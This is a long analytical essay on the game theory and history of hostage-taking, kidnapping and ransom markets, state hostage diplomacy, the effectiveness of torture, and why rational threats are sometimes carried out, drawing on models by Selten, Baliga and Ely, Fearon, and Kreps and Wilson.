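German commanders in Serbia called the people they shot in reprisal "hostages", often with little idea whether the partisans cared about them. A captor has more leverage when he knows who would grieve for the hostage and keeps the hostage alive while that person decides what to do.

Hostages have been used to guarantee promises and to extract concessions. A ruler who wanted others to trust his promise could hand over his own son, who would suffer if the ruler broke it. The ruler might gain as much from the agreement as the person holding his son. A kidnapper, by contrast, takes a hostage by force and leaves his victims worse off than if he had left them alone.

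### Hostages given as pledges

People in medieval Europe gave hostages to guarantee treaties, wartime commitments and financial transactions (Kosto, 2012, *Hostages in the Middle Ages*). Victors often demanded them from defeated opponents, so the giver sometimes had little choice. In principle, the holder could kill the hostage if the giver broke the agreement.

The hostage had to be precious to the giver. Suppose a lord thinks there is a 5% chance that the holder will kill the hostage if he breaks a treaty. If he hands over a son whose life he values at 2,000, his expected loss from breaking the treaty is 100, so he will keep it unless he can gain more than that by breaking it. If he hands over a cousin he values at 200, any gain above 10 would be enough for him to break it. The holder can also learn something about the lord's plans from the offer of a son, since a lord who already intended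 to break the treaty would be reluctant to part with him.

People often broke these agreements anyway, and Kosto found that holders rarely executed their hostages. Strange History's *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012) gives his count as about thirty killings in some 1,500 cases, or 2%. The risk after a broken agreement must have been higher, because the 1,500 cases presumably include agreements that both sides kept.

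A holder had little to gain by killing a hostage once the giver had broken his word. The death would not restore the agreement, and the holder could no longer use the hostage to negotiate a new one. A living hostage could also become an ally. Strange History describes how a British chief's son might grow up in Rome among the sons of senators and return home as a link between the two peoples, more like a foster child than a kidnapping victim. Even if nobody harmed the boy, the giver would still miss him and might lose his heir's loyalty.

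### Selten's kidnapping game

A kidnapper has the same difficulty as a medieval holder, because a dead captive is worth nothing to him. The economist Reinhard Selten (1976), in *Simple Game Model of Kidnapping*, worked out what this means for the bargaining. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out his game in these steps:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to seize someone.
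2. If he does, he demands a ransom, D.
3. The family offers an amount, C, which can be anything from nothing to D.
4. The kidnapper may kill the hostage in a way that does not serve his interests. The chance of this is a(1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1. It is zero if the family pays in full and a if it offers nothing.
5. If that does not happen, he chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing him.
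6. The police catch the kidnapper with probability q, whatever he did. If he released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

The way to solve the game is to start with the kidnapper's last choice and work backwards. Let X be what he loses if the police catch him after a release, Z what he loses if they catch him after a killing, and Y what killing costs him if he escapes. On average, his two options give him:

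Release: (1 − q)C − qX

Killing: −(1 − q)Y − qZ

Punishment for murder is at least as severe as punishment for kidnapping, so Z is at least as large as X. The kidnapper therefore does better by releasing the hostage, even when C is zero. If the family were sure he would always act in his own interest, it would offer nothing, and he would have no reason to kidnap anyone.

The threat works only because of step 4. Suppose a is 0.25, the police catch 10% of kidnappers, and the hostage's death would be a loss of 900 to the family. The table shows the family's best offer for different demands.

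| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance that the kidnapper kills | Average ransom he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0% | 180 |
| 250 | 125 | 12.5% | 98 |
| 300 | 50 | 21% | 36 |
| 400 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

The kidnapper does best by demanding 200, the most that the family will pay in full. If he asks for more, the family would rather risk the hostage's life than pay, and it offers him less. His best demand is given by the formula:

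D = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)]

Here W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. If a were 0.5 instead of 0.25, the kidnapper's best demand would rise from 200 to 333, so he gains by making the family think he might lose his temper. Sanseverino used the same tactic at Mordano when he warned the defenders that nobody could restrain the French.

If better policing raises the chance of capture to 20% in this model, the kidnapper's best demand rises to 225, because the family is more likely to recover its money and so is willing to pay more. But if capture costs him 1,000, his average gain falls from 80 to −20, and he is better off not kidnapping anyone.

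Iqbal and colleagues modified the kidnapping game so that the chance of capture depends on whether the kidnapper kills or releases the hostage. If the police search harder for a murderer, the kidnapper has even more reason to release the hostage. If they are more likely to catch him after a release, perhaps because the hostage can describe him, he may do better by killing, like the robber who kills a witness. A family that expected this would doubt that paying the ransom would save the hostage.

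Selten's model assumes a chance of an irrational killing without explaining it, and covers only one hostage. A captor who holds several can kill one to frighten the people negotiating for the rest. This is exemplary punishment, and it may well serve his interests. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can murder the hostage and blame the government.

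### Governments that refuse to concede

A family facing a kidnapper usually cares only about getting one person back, but a government also has to think about future kidnappings. Many governments therefore say they will never make concessions to terrorists. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit itself to this policy in advance. The government may have good reason to break its word once terrorists are holding someone it values highly.

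Suppose a government loses 50 by conceding, mainly because concessions encourage more kidnappings. It loses 20 if the terrorists kill an ordinary citizen and 80 if they kill a planeload of passengers or a minister's daughter. It will refuse in the first case and concede in the second, whatever it announced beforehand. If the terrorists gain 100 from a concession and lose 20 from a refusal, and they see a 30% chance that the government will value their captive enough to concede, they expect to gain 16 and will go ahead with the kidnapping. Unlike a government, which can always change its mind, an artificial agent might be able to bind itself to refuse.

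Lapan and Sandler also considered government spending to make attacks fail. If guards stopped half of the attempts in this example, and the terrorists lost 40 from each failure, they would lose an average of 12 per attempt. Security can therefore deter kidnappers who do not believe the government's announcement.

American policy grew out of particular crises. In 1970 the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped an American adviser, Dan Mitrione, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. Jenkins writes that the United States urged Uruguay to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. According to diplomatic cables made public decades later, the United States also urged Uruguay to threaten to execute prominent Tupamaro prisoners if the kidnappers killed Mitrione. The Tupamaros killed him ten days after seizing him.

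In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon, answering a reporter's question, said that the United States would not give in to blackmail, a position that became general policy. Hours after broadcasters in the Middle East carried his remarks, the terrorists murdered two Americans and a Belgian.

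The Reagan administration broke that policy in the 1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran so that Iran would get its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. Those allies released some hostages one at a time but kidnapped others, which gave them more people to trade.

### Whether refusal prevents kidnapping

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that refusing concessions deters kidnappings. They compared groups of countries that made concessions more or less often, and estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and between 26% and 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

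Jenkins is more doubtful. Kidnappers seized 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, only about eight a year, and he sees no clear change after 1973. The United States and Britain have the firmest policies against concessions, yet terrorists kidnapped more of their citizens than French or German ones. This comparison is weak evidence against refusing concessions, because it does not account for how many people from each country lived in dangerous places or how much the kidnappers hated each government.

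Studies agree more on what happens to the hostages. Jenkins cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western ones. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* likewise reports that hostages from European countries known to pay ransoms were more likely to be released. Hostility towards the United States explains some of this gap but probably not all of it, since jihadists were also hostile to France and released far more of its citizens.

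These findings could all be true if kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can reach, as Loertscher and Milton think they usually do. Suppose one in ten of the foreigners within reach is American. If the United States refuses to pay, the average captive becomes only about 10% less valuable to kidnappers. Kidnapping then falls a little for every nationality, but only the American hostages suffer from the refusal. Ransoms from other governments would raise the danger for everyone, including Americans.

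Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador that December. The rising number of prisoners suggests that concessions encouraged the kidnappers, but the government followed each release with mass arrests, often using torture in interrogations, and by the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined. They also declined in Uruguay, which had refused to make concessions.

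### How the ransom market keeps captives alive

Most kidnappers want money, and most of their victims survive. The New York Review of Books, citing a book by the economist Anja Shortland, reports that around 90% of hostages return alive. In The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* (2018), Shortland estimates that a hostage held for money has a 9% risk of dying during negotiations without kidnap insurance and a 2% risk with it. Some of that difference may come from who has insurance and where they work.

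Insurers need hostages to come home safely, or nobody would buy their policies. They also need ransoms to stay low, because large ones attract more criminals. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, describes how the professional negotiators hired by insurers pursue both aims. The negotiators have a relatively poor party, such as the family, talk to the kidnappers. They make sure nobody offers more money in response to a threat, since the kidnappers would then repeat and escalate their threats. They also try to settle on a sum that barely covers the kidnappers' costs.

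*The economics of kidnap insurance* (Conversable Economist, 2017) quotes one of Shortland's cases, in which kidnappers demanded $1 million for the owner of a Mexican company and threatened to mutilate him. The negotiator advised that similar cases had settled for about $100,000 and remarked that "we have yet to actually receive an ear". The hostage's brother offered $40,000, then raised the offer in smaller and smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers released him.

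In Selten's model, offering a tenth of the demand would have been almost as dangerous as offering nothing. The Mexican kidnappers probably never expected to get $1 million, and judged the offer by what they thought the family could raise. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, Shortland explains that kidnappers let a hostage go once holding him costs more than they expect to gain from the next increase. The kidnappers could see from the shrinking increases that they had little left to gain. When a family quickly agrees to a large ransom, kidnappers conclude instead that it can pay more.

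Overpaying a ransom also endangers other people. For decades, Somali pirates hijacked a few ships a year and settled for low six-figure sums. Then anxious negotiators began offering millions to settle faster, and piracy grew into a threat to global trade. To prevent this, the twenty or so insurers that cover kidnapping all work through Lloyd's of London, where they share information about cases. The Economist reports that Lloyd's may expel an insurer whose negotiators act irresponsibly.

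The system does not cover terrorist kidnappings, because the law forbids insurers to help pay ransoms to designated terrorist groups. Shortland blames the bad outcomes of these cases partly on nervous officials who paid millions. Her comparison makes the insurers look somewhat better than it should, since terrorists often want publicity or revenge as well as money.

### States that detain foreigners

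A government can arrest a foreigner, charge him with a crime and wait for his own government to offer something. It has no police to fear, so q, the probability of capture in Selten's model, is zero. Its threat is easy to believe because keeping one more prisoner costs it very little and, unlike a kidnapper who kills his hostage, it can go on hurting the prisoner without destroying his value.

States can therefore wait much longer than criminals. Control Risks' *The Global Advisor Kidnap & extortive crime* (2026) reports that 85% of the abductions it recorded in the last quarter of 2025 ended in less than eight days. Robert Gilman, a former US Marine, spent 1,666 days in Russian captivity before his release in August 2026. *Advocate tells freed Marine vet's physical, psychological torment in Russian prison* (McGreevy, 2026) reports an advocate's account of Gilman's beatings.

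Companies can be targets too. In November 2024 Mali's military government detained employees of an international mining company during a dispute with the company. According to Control Risks, the two sides settled in the last quarter of 2025 and the employees then went free.

It is often hard to prove that a state is holding someone for leverage, because the state can insist that it is only enforcing its laws. In the summer of 2026, China detained an employee of a Czech defence supplier during a dispute over espionage (IBTimes UK, *Czech Defence Supplier Employee Detained in China Amid Fears of 'Hostage Diplomacy'*, 2026). Peter Dahlin, founder of the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, believes that China wants the Czech government to free an alleged Chinese spy (IANS, *China turning to 'hostage diplomacy' to pressure foreign governments*, 2026). That would explain the timing, but Dahlin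 is inferring the motive.

Alistair Burt, Britain's first special envoy for complex consular affairs, warned in October 2026 that state hostage-taking was increasing. *UK envoy warns that state hostage-taking on the rise* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that Burt hopes to build a stronger network of Western and Gulf states to combat it. Such a network would face the problem that Lloyd's solved for insurers, since each government wants its own citizens back and other countries bear much of the harm if it concedes too much. Governments have no equivalent of expulsion from Lloyd's to deter one another from doing so.

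## Whether torture extracts information or spreads fear

A torturer often wants something from the prisoner, unlike a government that detains a foreigner as leverage over other people. Sullivan (2014) reports that about 80% of states faced allegations of torture in an average year between 1981 and 2010.

A torturer who wants information needs true answers, but one who wants a confession only needs the victim to say certain words, which he may have chosen in advance. Some early modern courts tortured people accused of witchcraft until they confessed to impossible things. A government that uses torture to frighten its people may not need the victim to say anything, because it is trying to influence those who hear about the torture. Torture used this way is exemplary punishment, like breaking a criminal on the wheel, though the government may deny using it.

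Each purpose should lead to a different pattern of torture:

| Purpose | Likely victims | Secret or open | When the torturer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People who seem to know something useful | Secret, so that accomplices do not change their plans | When the prisoner seems to have nothing more to tell |
| Confession | The accused, guilty or not | Secret, if the confession has to look voluntary | When the prisoner confesses |
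| Fear | People like those the government wants to frighten | Widely known, even if officials deny it | When the torturer chooses, since talking does not help |

These patterns are only a guide, because torturers often have several purposes at once and some of them enjoy the work.

### Two promises an interrogator cannot keep

*Torture and the Commitment Problem* (Baliga and Ely, 2016) models an interrogator who wants only information and does not know whether his prisoner has any. In each period, he can demand information he can check and torture the prisoner for refusing. The interrogator also loses something by torturing, if only time he could spend questioning someone else.

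A prisoner who talks reveals that he is informed and may know more, which gives the interrogator a reason to continue. The interrogator therefore cannot assure him that talking will end the torture. An al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote warns members that giving up a little information will only bring worse torture. The threat to continue if the prisoner stays silent is not credible either, because the longer he is silent, the more likely it seems that he knows nothing. The interrogator will eventually stop, and an informed prisoner can try to hold out until then. In the compliance condition, the lack of assurance raises the chance of further torture if the prisoner complies (q), and the lack of credibility lowers the chance if he refuses (p).

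Suppose an informed prisoner would give up information worth 10 to avoid one session of torture, and the interrogator loses 5 from each session. There is a 50% chance that the prisoner has information worth 100. If the interrogator could commit himself in advance, he would threaten ten sessions and promise to stop if the prisoner told him everything. An informed prisoner would then talk. The interrogator would gain 100 half the time and lose 50 the other half by torturing someone who knew nothing, for an average gain of 25.

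An interrogator who decides session by session does much worse. If he plans only one session, an informed prisoner will give up 10 to avoid it, and the average gain is 2.5. If he plans two, an informed prisoner would give up 20 to avoid both. But if every informed prisoner talked in the first session, the interrogator would know that anyone still silent knew nothing, and he would cancel the second. The second session is a believable threat only if at least half of the informed prisoners hold out through the first. The average gain then drops to 1.25, so the interrogator can get at most 2.5, a tenth of what he could get by binding himself.

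He can achieve even this figure only if he can commit to a whole session. If he can reconsider halfway through, his best average gain falls to 1.25, and it approaches zero as the sessions get shorter. Torture is worth even less when a bomb will explode at a known time. The interrogator cannot promise to stop, so he has to wait to start until so little time remains that the deadline will force him to stop.

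Handing the prisoner to someone who enjoys torture would make the threat of torture credible, but such a person would not stop when the prisoner talked. Having a harsher method available can also make a milder one less effective, because a prisoner who talks to end sleep deprivation may expect waterboarding next. Baliga and Ely find that small payments avoid these problems, since the interrogator gets some information each time he pays.

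The result depends heavily on what the interrogator already knows. If earlier investigation had raised the chance that the prisoner was informed from 50% to 90%, the interrogator in the example could gain as much as 63 on average. A regime that loses almost nothing by torturing uninformed people can also make a more credible threat.

Torture may produce confessions more reliably than information, because a torturer who wants only a confession has no reason to continue once he gets one, and an innocent person can confess as easily as a guilty one.

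### Why innocent prisoners give answers

In Baliga and Ely's model, the interrogator can check what he hears, but Schiemann's *Tortured Logic* (2017) considers interrogators who may not recognize the truth. His model has cooperative prisoners who talk under threat, resistant ones who never tell the truth, and innocent ones who know nothing. The prisoner does not know whether the interrogator wants information or is a sadist who will torture him anyway.

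An innocent prisoner cannot answer an open question about where a safe house is. If the interrogator asks whether it is at a particular address, the prisoner can say yes to stop the pain. An informed prisoner can also say yes to an address he knows is wrong. The interrogator learns nothing new from either of them and may not be able to tell them apart.

The interrogator gets all the prisoner's information in only two of the model's eight possible outcomes, and both involve torturing innocent people. In one of them, she keeps torturing the informed prisoner after he has told her everything, because she thinks he is holding back.

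Schiemann cites the political scientist Darius Rejali's estimate that the French arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent during the Battle of Algiers. Suppose an interrogator asks one insurgent and 15 innocent prisoners the same leading question, and the insurgent and half of the innocent prisoners say yes. Only about 12% of the yes answers then come from someone who knows anything.

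An interrogator with a mistaken theory may also reject true answers and continue the torture until the prisoner agrees with him. Baliga and Ely cite Lawrence Wilkerson, a former chief of staff at the US State Department, on a prisoner named al-Libi who described contacts between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda. Wilkerson said there had been no such contacts and that al-Libi had only wanted the torture to stop.

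### The Inquisition's patient torture

Rejali also published a comparative history of torture in 2007. *Torture Is Not a Game* reports his conclusion that torture sometimes works, but is unlikely to work in a battle or an emergency, when interrogators most need it to. Interrogators rarely keep records good enough to test such claims, but the Spanish Inquisition did.

The political scientist Ron Hassner studied a manuscript covering 1,046 cases before the Inquisition's court in Toledo between 1575 and 1610. According to a summary in *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), the court tortured 123 of the suspects, 29% of whom confessed. Every confession was close enough to what the court already knew to lead to a conviction.

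The inquisitors could spend years building a case and holding the suspect without telling him the charges. They knew that leading questions produced the answers they wanted, so they usually told the prisoner only to speak the truth. In Mexico City in 1596, Pedro Rodríguez Saz at first insisted that the witnesses against him had lied. After the second turn of the cord around his arms, he described a Jewish fast he had attended, naming the house and most of the guests. *Corroborative Torture* (Hassner 2022) examines eleven instances of torture from a later wave of these trials, where the inquisitors used torture to confirm evidence rather than to search for it.

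The historian Soyer (2017) considers testimony under torture highly unreliable and notes that historians now question much of the Inquisition's evidence against alleged secret Jews. A confession that matches earlier testimony is weak proof if the earlier witnesses also feared torture. We also cannot tell from the records how many of the Toledo prisoners who stayed silent had anything to confess. Still, inquisitors who did not suggest answers avoided a main source of false confessions in Schiemann's model.

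The Inquisition's methods also fit Baliga and Ely's model, since the inquisitors had strong evidence before they began and could hold prisoners for years. Those methods would help little against an imminent attack. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) concludes from historical and recent evidence that torture has taken weeks or months to yield information, usually in fragments that confirm or contradict what interrogators already suspect. *Intelligence and Interrogation*, an abstract on Hassner's website, says that history offers no example even remotely like the "ticking bomb" of popular debate.

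### The CIA's interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 prisoners. These included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, and keeping people awake for up to 180 hours. The US Senate Intelligence Committee published its findings on the programme in 2014. According to the text in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, seven of the 39 produced no intelligence, and several others made up information about terrorist threats.

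The committee examined 20 of the successes the CIA cited most often and rejected all of them. In some cases, the prisoners' information had nothing to do with the success. In others, the CIA already had the information from other sources, or the prisoner had given it before the torture began.

Some CIA officers also gave prisoners little reason to think that talking would help. They led several prisoners to believe they would never leave custody alive. One interrogator told his prisoner there would be no trial, because the outside world must never learn how the interrogator had treated him.

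The CIA (2013) replied that the programme as a whole had produced unique intelligence that disrupted plots and saved lives. It took no position on whether it could have got the same intelligence in other ways, because it considered the answer unknowable. It admitted that it had never made a comprehensive, independent study of whether the techniques worked, and that contractors who helped design and use them had also helped assess them.

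*Forum on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) Report* (McAllister, Kirshner and colleagues, 2015) collects responses from four political scientists. One of them, Austin Long, makes a strong case that torture can yield information. He argues that the committee was wrong to dismiss answers that confirmed what the CIA already suspected, because an interrogator who knows nothing about a subject cannot tell when a prisoner is lying.

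Long's main example is Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged planner of the 2001 attacks. Interrogators noticed that he was more accurate when he thought they could check his answers. The CIA already knew that he had sent Majid Khan to deliver money to Zubair. After interrogators told Mohammed they had Khan's emails, he admitted the money was for Hambali, a major figure in a plot in Southeast Asia. This confirmed a suspected link between Hambali and Zubair. When another CIA source was contacted from a telephone number connected to Zubair, officers could recognize the contact as an important lead.

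Mohammed gave some of his information after the torture had stopped, but Long thinks he still feared that it would resume if he lied. Long argues that torture could have been effective even if it was unnecessary. He also points to Algiers, where the French combined electric shocks and other brutal methods with a secret police file on criminals and insurgent sympathizers. Even a historian critical of these methods wrote that the French campaign, which involved more than interrogation, achieved impressive results in less than three months.

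In Long's own examples, the effect of pain is hard to separate from the effect of having good evidence. Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War, got useful information from captured Allied airmen without torture. He built rapport with them and knew so much about their units that lying seemed pointless. CIA interrogators concluded that the prisoner Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri was already co-operating, but headquarters insisted that he knew more. It sent a new team to resume the torture, and he never provided what headquarters wanted.

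Torture can probably extract true information from some prisoners, especially when interrogators can check the answers. The CIA's records do not show that it works better than questioning the same prisoners with the same evidence but without torture.

### Torture as a message

Police who arrest many innocent people may learn little from torturing them but still frighten the population. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 are dissidents. The police torture 30 dissidents and, at the Algiers ratio, 450 other people. A dissident faces a 30% risk of torture, and anyone else faces a risk of about 4.5%. Most of the victims are innocent, but people are much safer if they stay out of politics.

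A government that uses torture to frighten people has to let them find out about it. It can release a victim to tell his neighbours, or leave a body where they will find it, and still deny responsibility. If the police release someone after he agrees to inform on his friends, others may believe that giving in will save them. A mutilated body shows what the police are willing to do, but it doesn't assure people that they will be spared if they comply.

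There is little evidence on whether such messages reduce dissent. *The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency* (Sullivan, 2014) was the first local statistical study of killings after torture. Sullivan used monthly data from Guatemalan municipalities between 1977 and 1994, during the country's civil war. He matched similar places and compared how killings changed after government forces tortured people. Killings by insurgents showed no reliable change, but killings by government forces rose significantly.

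Killings by insurgents did not fall, so torture probably neither frightened them into stopping nor gave the army the information to defeat them. Sullivan suggests that insurgents may have adapted or won public sympathy. Government killings rose, perhaps because soldiers acted on names they got from prisoners, true or false, or because the army tortured and killed more people during the same offensives. The study covers only short-term changes, and its measure would not show whether frightened villagers stopped attending meetings or giving food to the rebels.

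Pape, who also contributed to McAllister and colleagues' forum, argues that torture can provoke the same kind of anger as indiscriminate violence, even when the torturer chooses victims carefully. He writes that torture humiliates the victim, and that the more people know about it, the more the victim's community shares in the humiliation. He believes that American torture helped violent Islamist groups to recruit. Since the CIA tried to keep its interrogations secret, this is better evidence about the effects of exposing secret torture than about torture that a government wants people to see. The public display of bodies in occupied Italy is a closer parallel, and the reprisals there led more young people to join the resistance.

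## Why rational threats are sometimes carried out

Armies have massacred cities that could have surrendered, and kidnappers have killed hostages whose families were still bargaining. Anger and poor judgement explain some of these cases, but such harm can also happen when everyone involved reasons well. It should never happen when both sides understand the threat perfectly. A target that believes the threat and would rather comply than suffer will comply. If the target knows that the threat is a bluff, it will refuse, and the threatener has nothing to gain by going ahead.

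### When a threat pays although some targets refuse

A threatener demands D from a target and would lose K by carrying out the threat. Once the target has refused, the threatener does better by backing down, as in the kidnapping game. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes in a research agenda on conflict between AI systems that rational agents therefore never carry out threats in a single encounter of this kind.

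Now give the threatener a commitment device, which makes it carry out the threat even if it would rather not. Anger can serve as one. Let r be the share of targets that refuse anyway. The threatener gains D from every target that pays and loses K on every one that refuses, so its average gain is:

(1 − r)D − rK

The threatener's average gain is positive when r is below D/(D + K). With D = 10, K = 5 and r = 0.2, it gains 7 on average and harms one target in five, whereas it harmed nobody before it could commit to carrying out its threats.

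That sum does not include the victim's suffering. A threatener that cares only about its own gains would do equally well by threatening to break a window or to torture a child, if either act would reduce its payoff by 5 and the same share of targets refused. In practice, fewer people would refuse when threatened with the torture of a child, which gives the threatener a reason to prefer that threat.

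Refusing more often does not always protect targets as a group. If r, the share of targets who refuse, rises to 0.6, the threatener still gains 1 on average and harms three targets in five. Once r passes two-thirds, the threatener loses on average, so a rational one stops making threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described a target who may not be worth threatening. In the early 1950s, British and American diplomats warned Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, that he would ruin his country if he did not compromise over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. He wore pyjamas and reportedly wept, and the diplomats could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling remarked that people will probably not bother to threaten someone who cannot understand the threat, because it cannot work.

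Schelling also argued that binding oneself to a disastrous threat would not be crazy if the other side was certain to understand the consequences and control itself, which amounts to requiring that r be zero. The sum above shows that a threatener may profit from binding itself even when r is well above zero.

### Private information

A target may fully believe a threat and still refuse because the demand is too high. The threatener often cannot tell which demands the target would accept, since only the target knows what it would give up to avoid the harm. Suppose the harm would cause different targets losses from 0 to 50, with every value equally likely, and each target gives in if the demand is smaller than its own loss. The threatener still loses 5 by carrying out the threat.

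| Demand | Targets that refuse | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 40% | 10.0 |
| 22.5 | 45% | 10.1 |
| 30 | 60% | 9.0 |
| 40 | 80% | 4.0 |

The threatener does best by demanding 22.5 and harming almost half of its targets. It could avoid nearly all refusals by demanding very little, but then it would gain little.

A crueller threat leads to more suffering. If the harm were twice as bad for every target, the threatener's best demand would rise to 47.5, and 47.5% of targets would refuse it. The threatener would use the extra fear to demand more, so it would harm about as many people as before, and each would suffer about twice as much.

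If the threatener could see what each target stood to lose, it would demand slightly less than that, and everyone would pay. Nobody would suffer the threatened harm, but the targets' average loss, counting both payments and harm, would rise from about 17 to 25. Targets therefore have good reason to hide how much they would pay, even though their secrecy leads to all the suffering in this example.

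In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used the same trade-off to explain why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. But if one state does not know how much the other fears war, its best demand usually carries some risk of war, unless its own costs of fighting are large.

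The states may also disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, war looks worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Fearon argues that two fully rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so each must know something the other does not. This doesn't explain why they don't share what they know.

Neither state in a dispute has a reason to believe the other when it says that it would fight. If saying so were enough to reduce an opponent's demands, every state would say it, and the statement would carry no information. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria so that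 Germany would not look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

A state can make its warning more believable by mobilizing troops, because a state that did not mean to fight would be afraid to mobilize. But mobilization is convincing only because it creates a real danger of war, so states may have to risk war to show that they are serious.

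Some secrets are also too valuable to reveal. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a good plan for exploiting them, but the Russians would not have believed a bare claim that its army was strong, and explaining the plan would have spoiled it.

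Better information makes this kind of harm rarer if the other side can check it. Better reasoning does not help if the missing facts stay secret, though it may matter more in practice than the theory suggests. Fearon knew of no clear case in which an enemy's firmness led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances of winning, as fully rational leaders should. He suggests that the difficulty of predicting how a war will go may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do. Stronger commitment to threats makes the harm more common, since it raised the share of targets harmed from zero to one in five.

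### Reputation before later opponents

A threatener that has not committed itself in advance may still carry out a threat because later targets will see whether it does. The calculation for a besieging army assumed that a massacre in one city would change what the next city expected. In the 1970s Selten, who also devised the kidnapping game, found that this assumption is surprisingly hard to justify if everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is too.

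*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) sets out Selten's argument about a chain store with branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. Because everyone can predict this, a price war in the second-last town would not frighten the last rival, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the chain never fights and every rival opens a shop.

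Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by letting rivals suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, since sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary and bring in every later rival. Even if rivals think there is only one chance in a thousand that the chain enjoys fighting, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain.

A strong reputation can keep harm rare because few people test it. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) found that when rivals have different prospects elsewhere, only those with the poorest alternatives challenge a chain that is expected to fight. Suppose a price war is worth 0 to a rival, entering unopposed is worth 1, and staying out is worth at least 0.75. If rivals initially see a one-in-a-million chance that the chain always fights, a chain that does so will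 have to fight at most nine times, however many towns it operates in. They also found that a threatener will accept greater losses for a reputation it can use often and soon.

Harm becomes more common when both sides have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also considered a single rival that repeatedly challenges the chain store, with neither sure how tough the other is. Each may keep fighting, hoping the other will give up first, although both lose money meanwhile. Fearon applies this to small nations, such as Finland or the Chechens, which may fight a war they expect to lose to show that they are hard to subjugate. Governments do something similar when they refuse to pay ransoms, and their citizens held hostage suffer as a result.

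Better information prevents harm done to build a reputation only if everyone knows that everyone else has it. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, two rivals both know that a chain store would rather share the market than fight, but the chain is unsure whether the second rival knows this. Fighting the first rival lowers the chain's payoff by 0.2 but has a 50% chance of keeping out the second, which would be worth 1. The chain therefore gains 0.3 on average by fighting, even though the first rival knows it would rather share.

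Better reasoning can make punishment either less or more likely. In Selten's chain-store game, it rules out punishment altogether. But if rivals are slightly unsure whether a threatener is cruel, an ordinary threatener that reasons well can see how much it would gain by acting cruel. A chain that could visibly commit itself to fighting would not need to show later rivals that it will fight, though it would still have to punish any that entered.

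These models show that cruelty for the sake of reputation can be rational, but they are a poor guide to how often it is. Kreps and Wilson admit that their results depend heavily on which small doubt they assume. They suspect that a modeller could get almost any result by choosing the doubt cleverly.

### Punishment by mistake

A threatener also has to find out who complied. An army might threaten to burn any village that hides rebels, and rely on informers to identify those villages. Suppose the informers accuse 70% of the villages that hide rebels and 10% of those that do not. A village would lose 100 if the army burned it and 20 by turning the rebels away. If the army burns every accused village, a village that hides rebels loses 70 on average, while one that turns them away loses 30, including 10 from the risk of a false accusation. Every village therefore turns the rebels away, but the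 army still burns one in ten because of false accusations.

Suppose an army threatens to burn any village that appears to be hiding rebels, and the threat deters every village from hiding them. The army can then work out that every village it burns is innocent. But if it stopped burning them for that reason, villages could hide rebels safely, and the threat would no longer deter them.

Edward Green and Robert Porter found the same pattern among businesses in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms in a cartel agree to limit their output, but each can see only the market price. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that customers are buying less. To deter cheating, the firms have to respond to a low enough price with a price war, so price wars break out from time to time even though nobody cheats.

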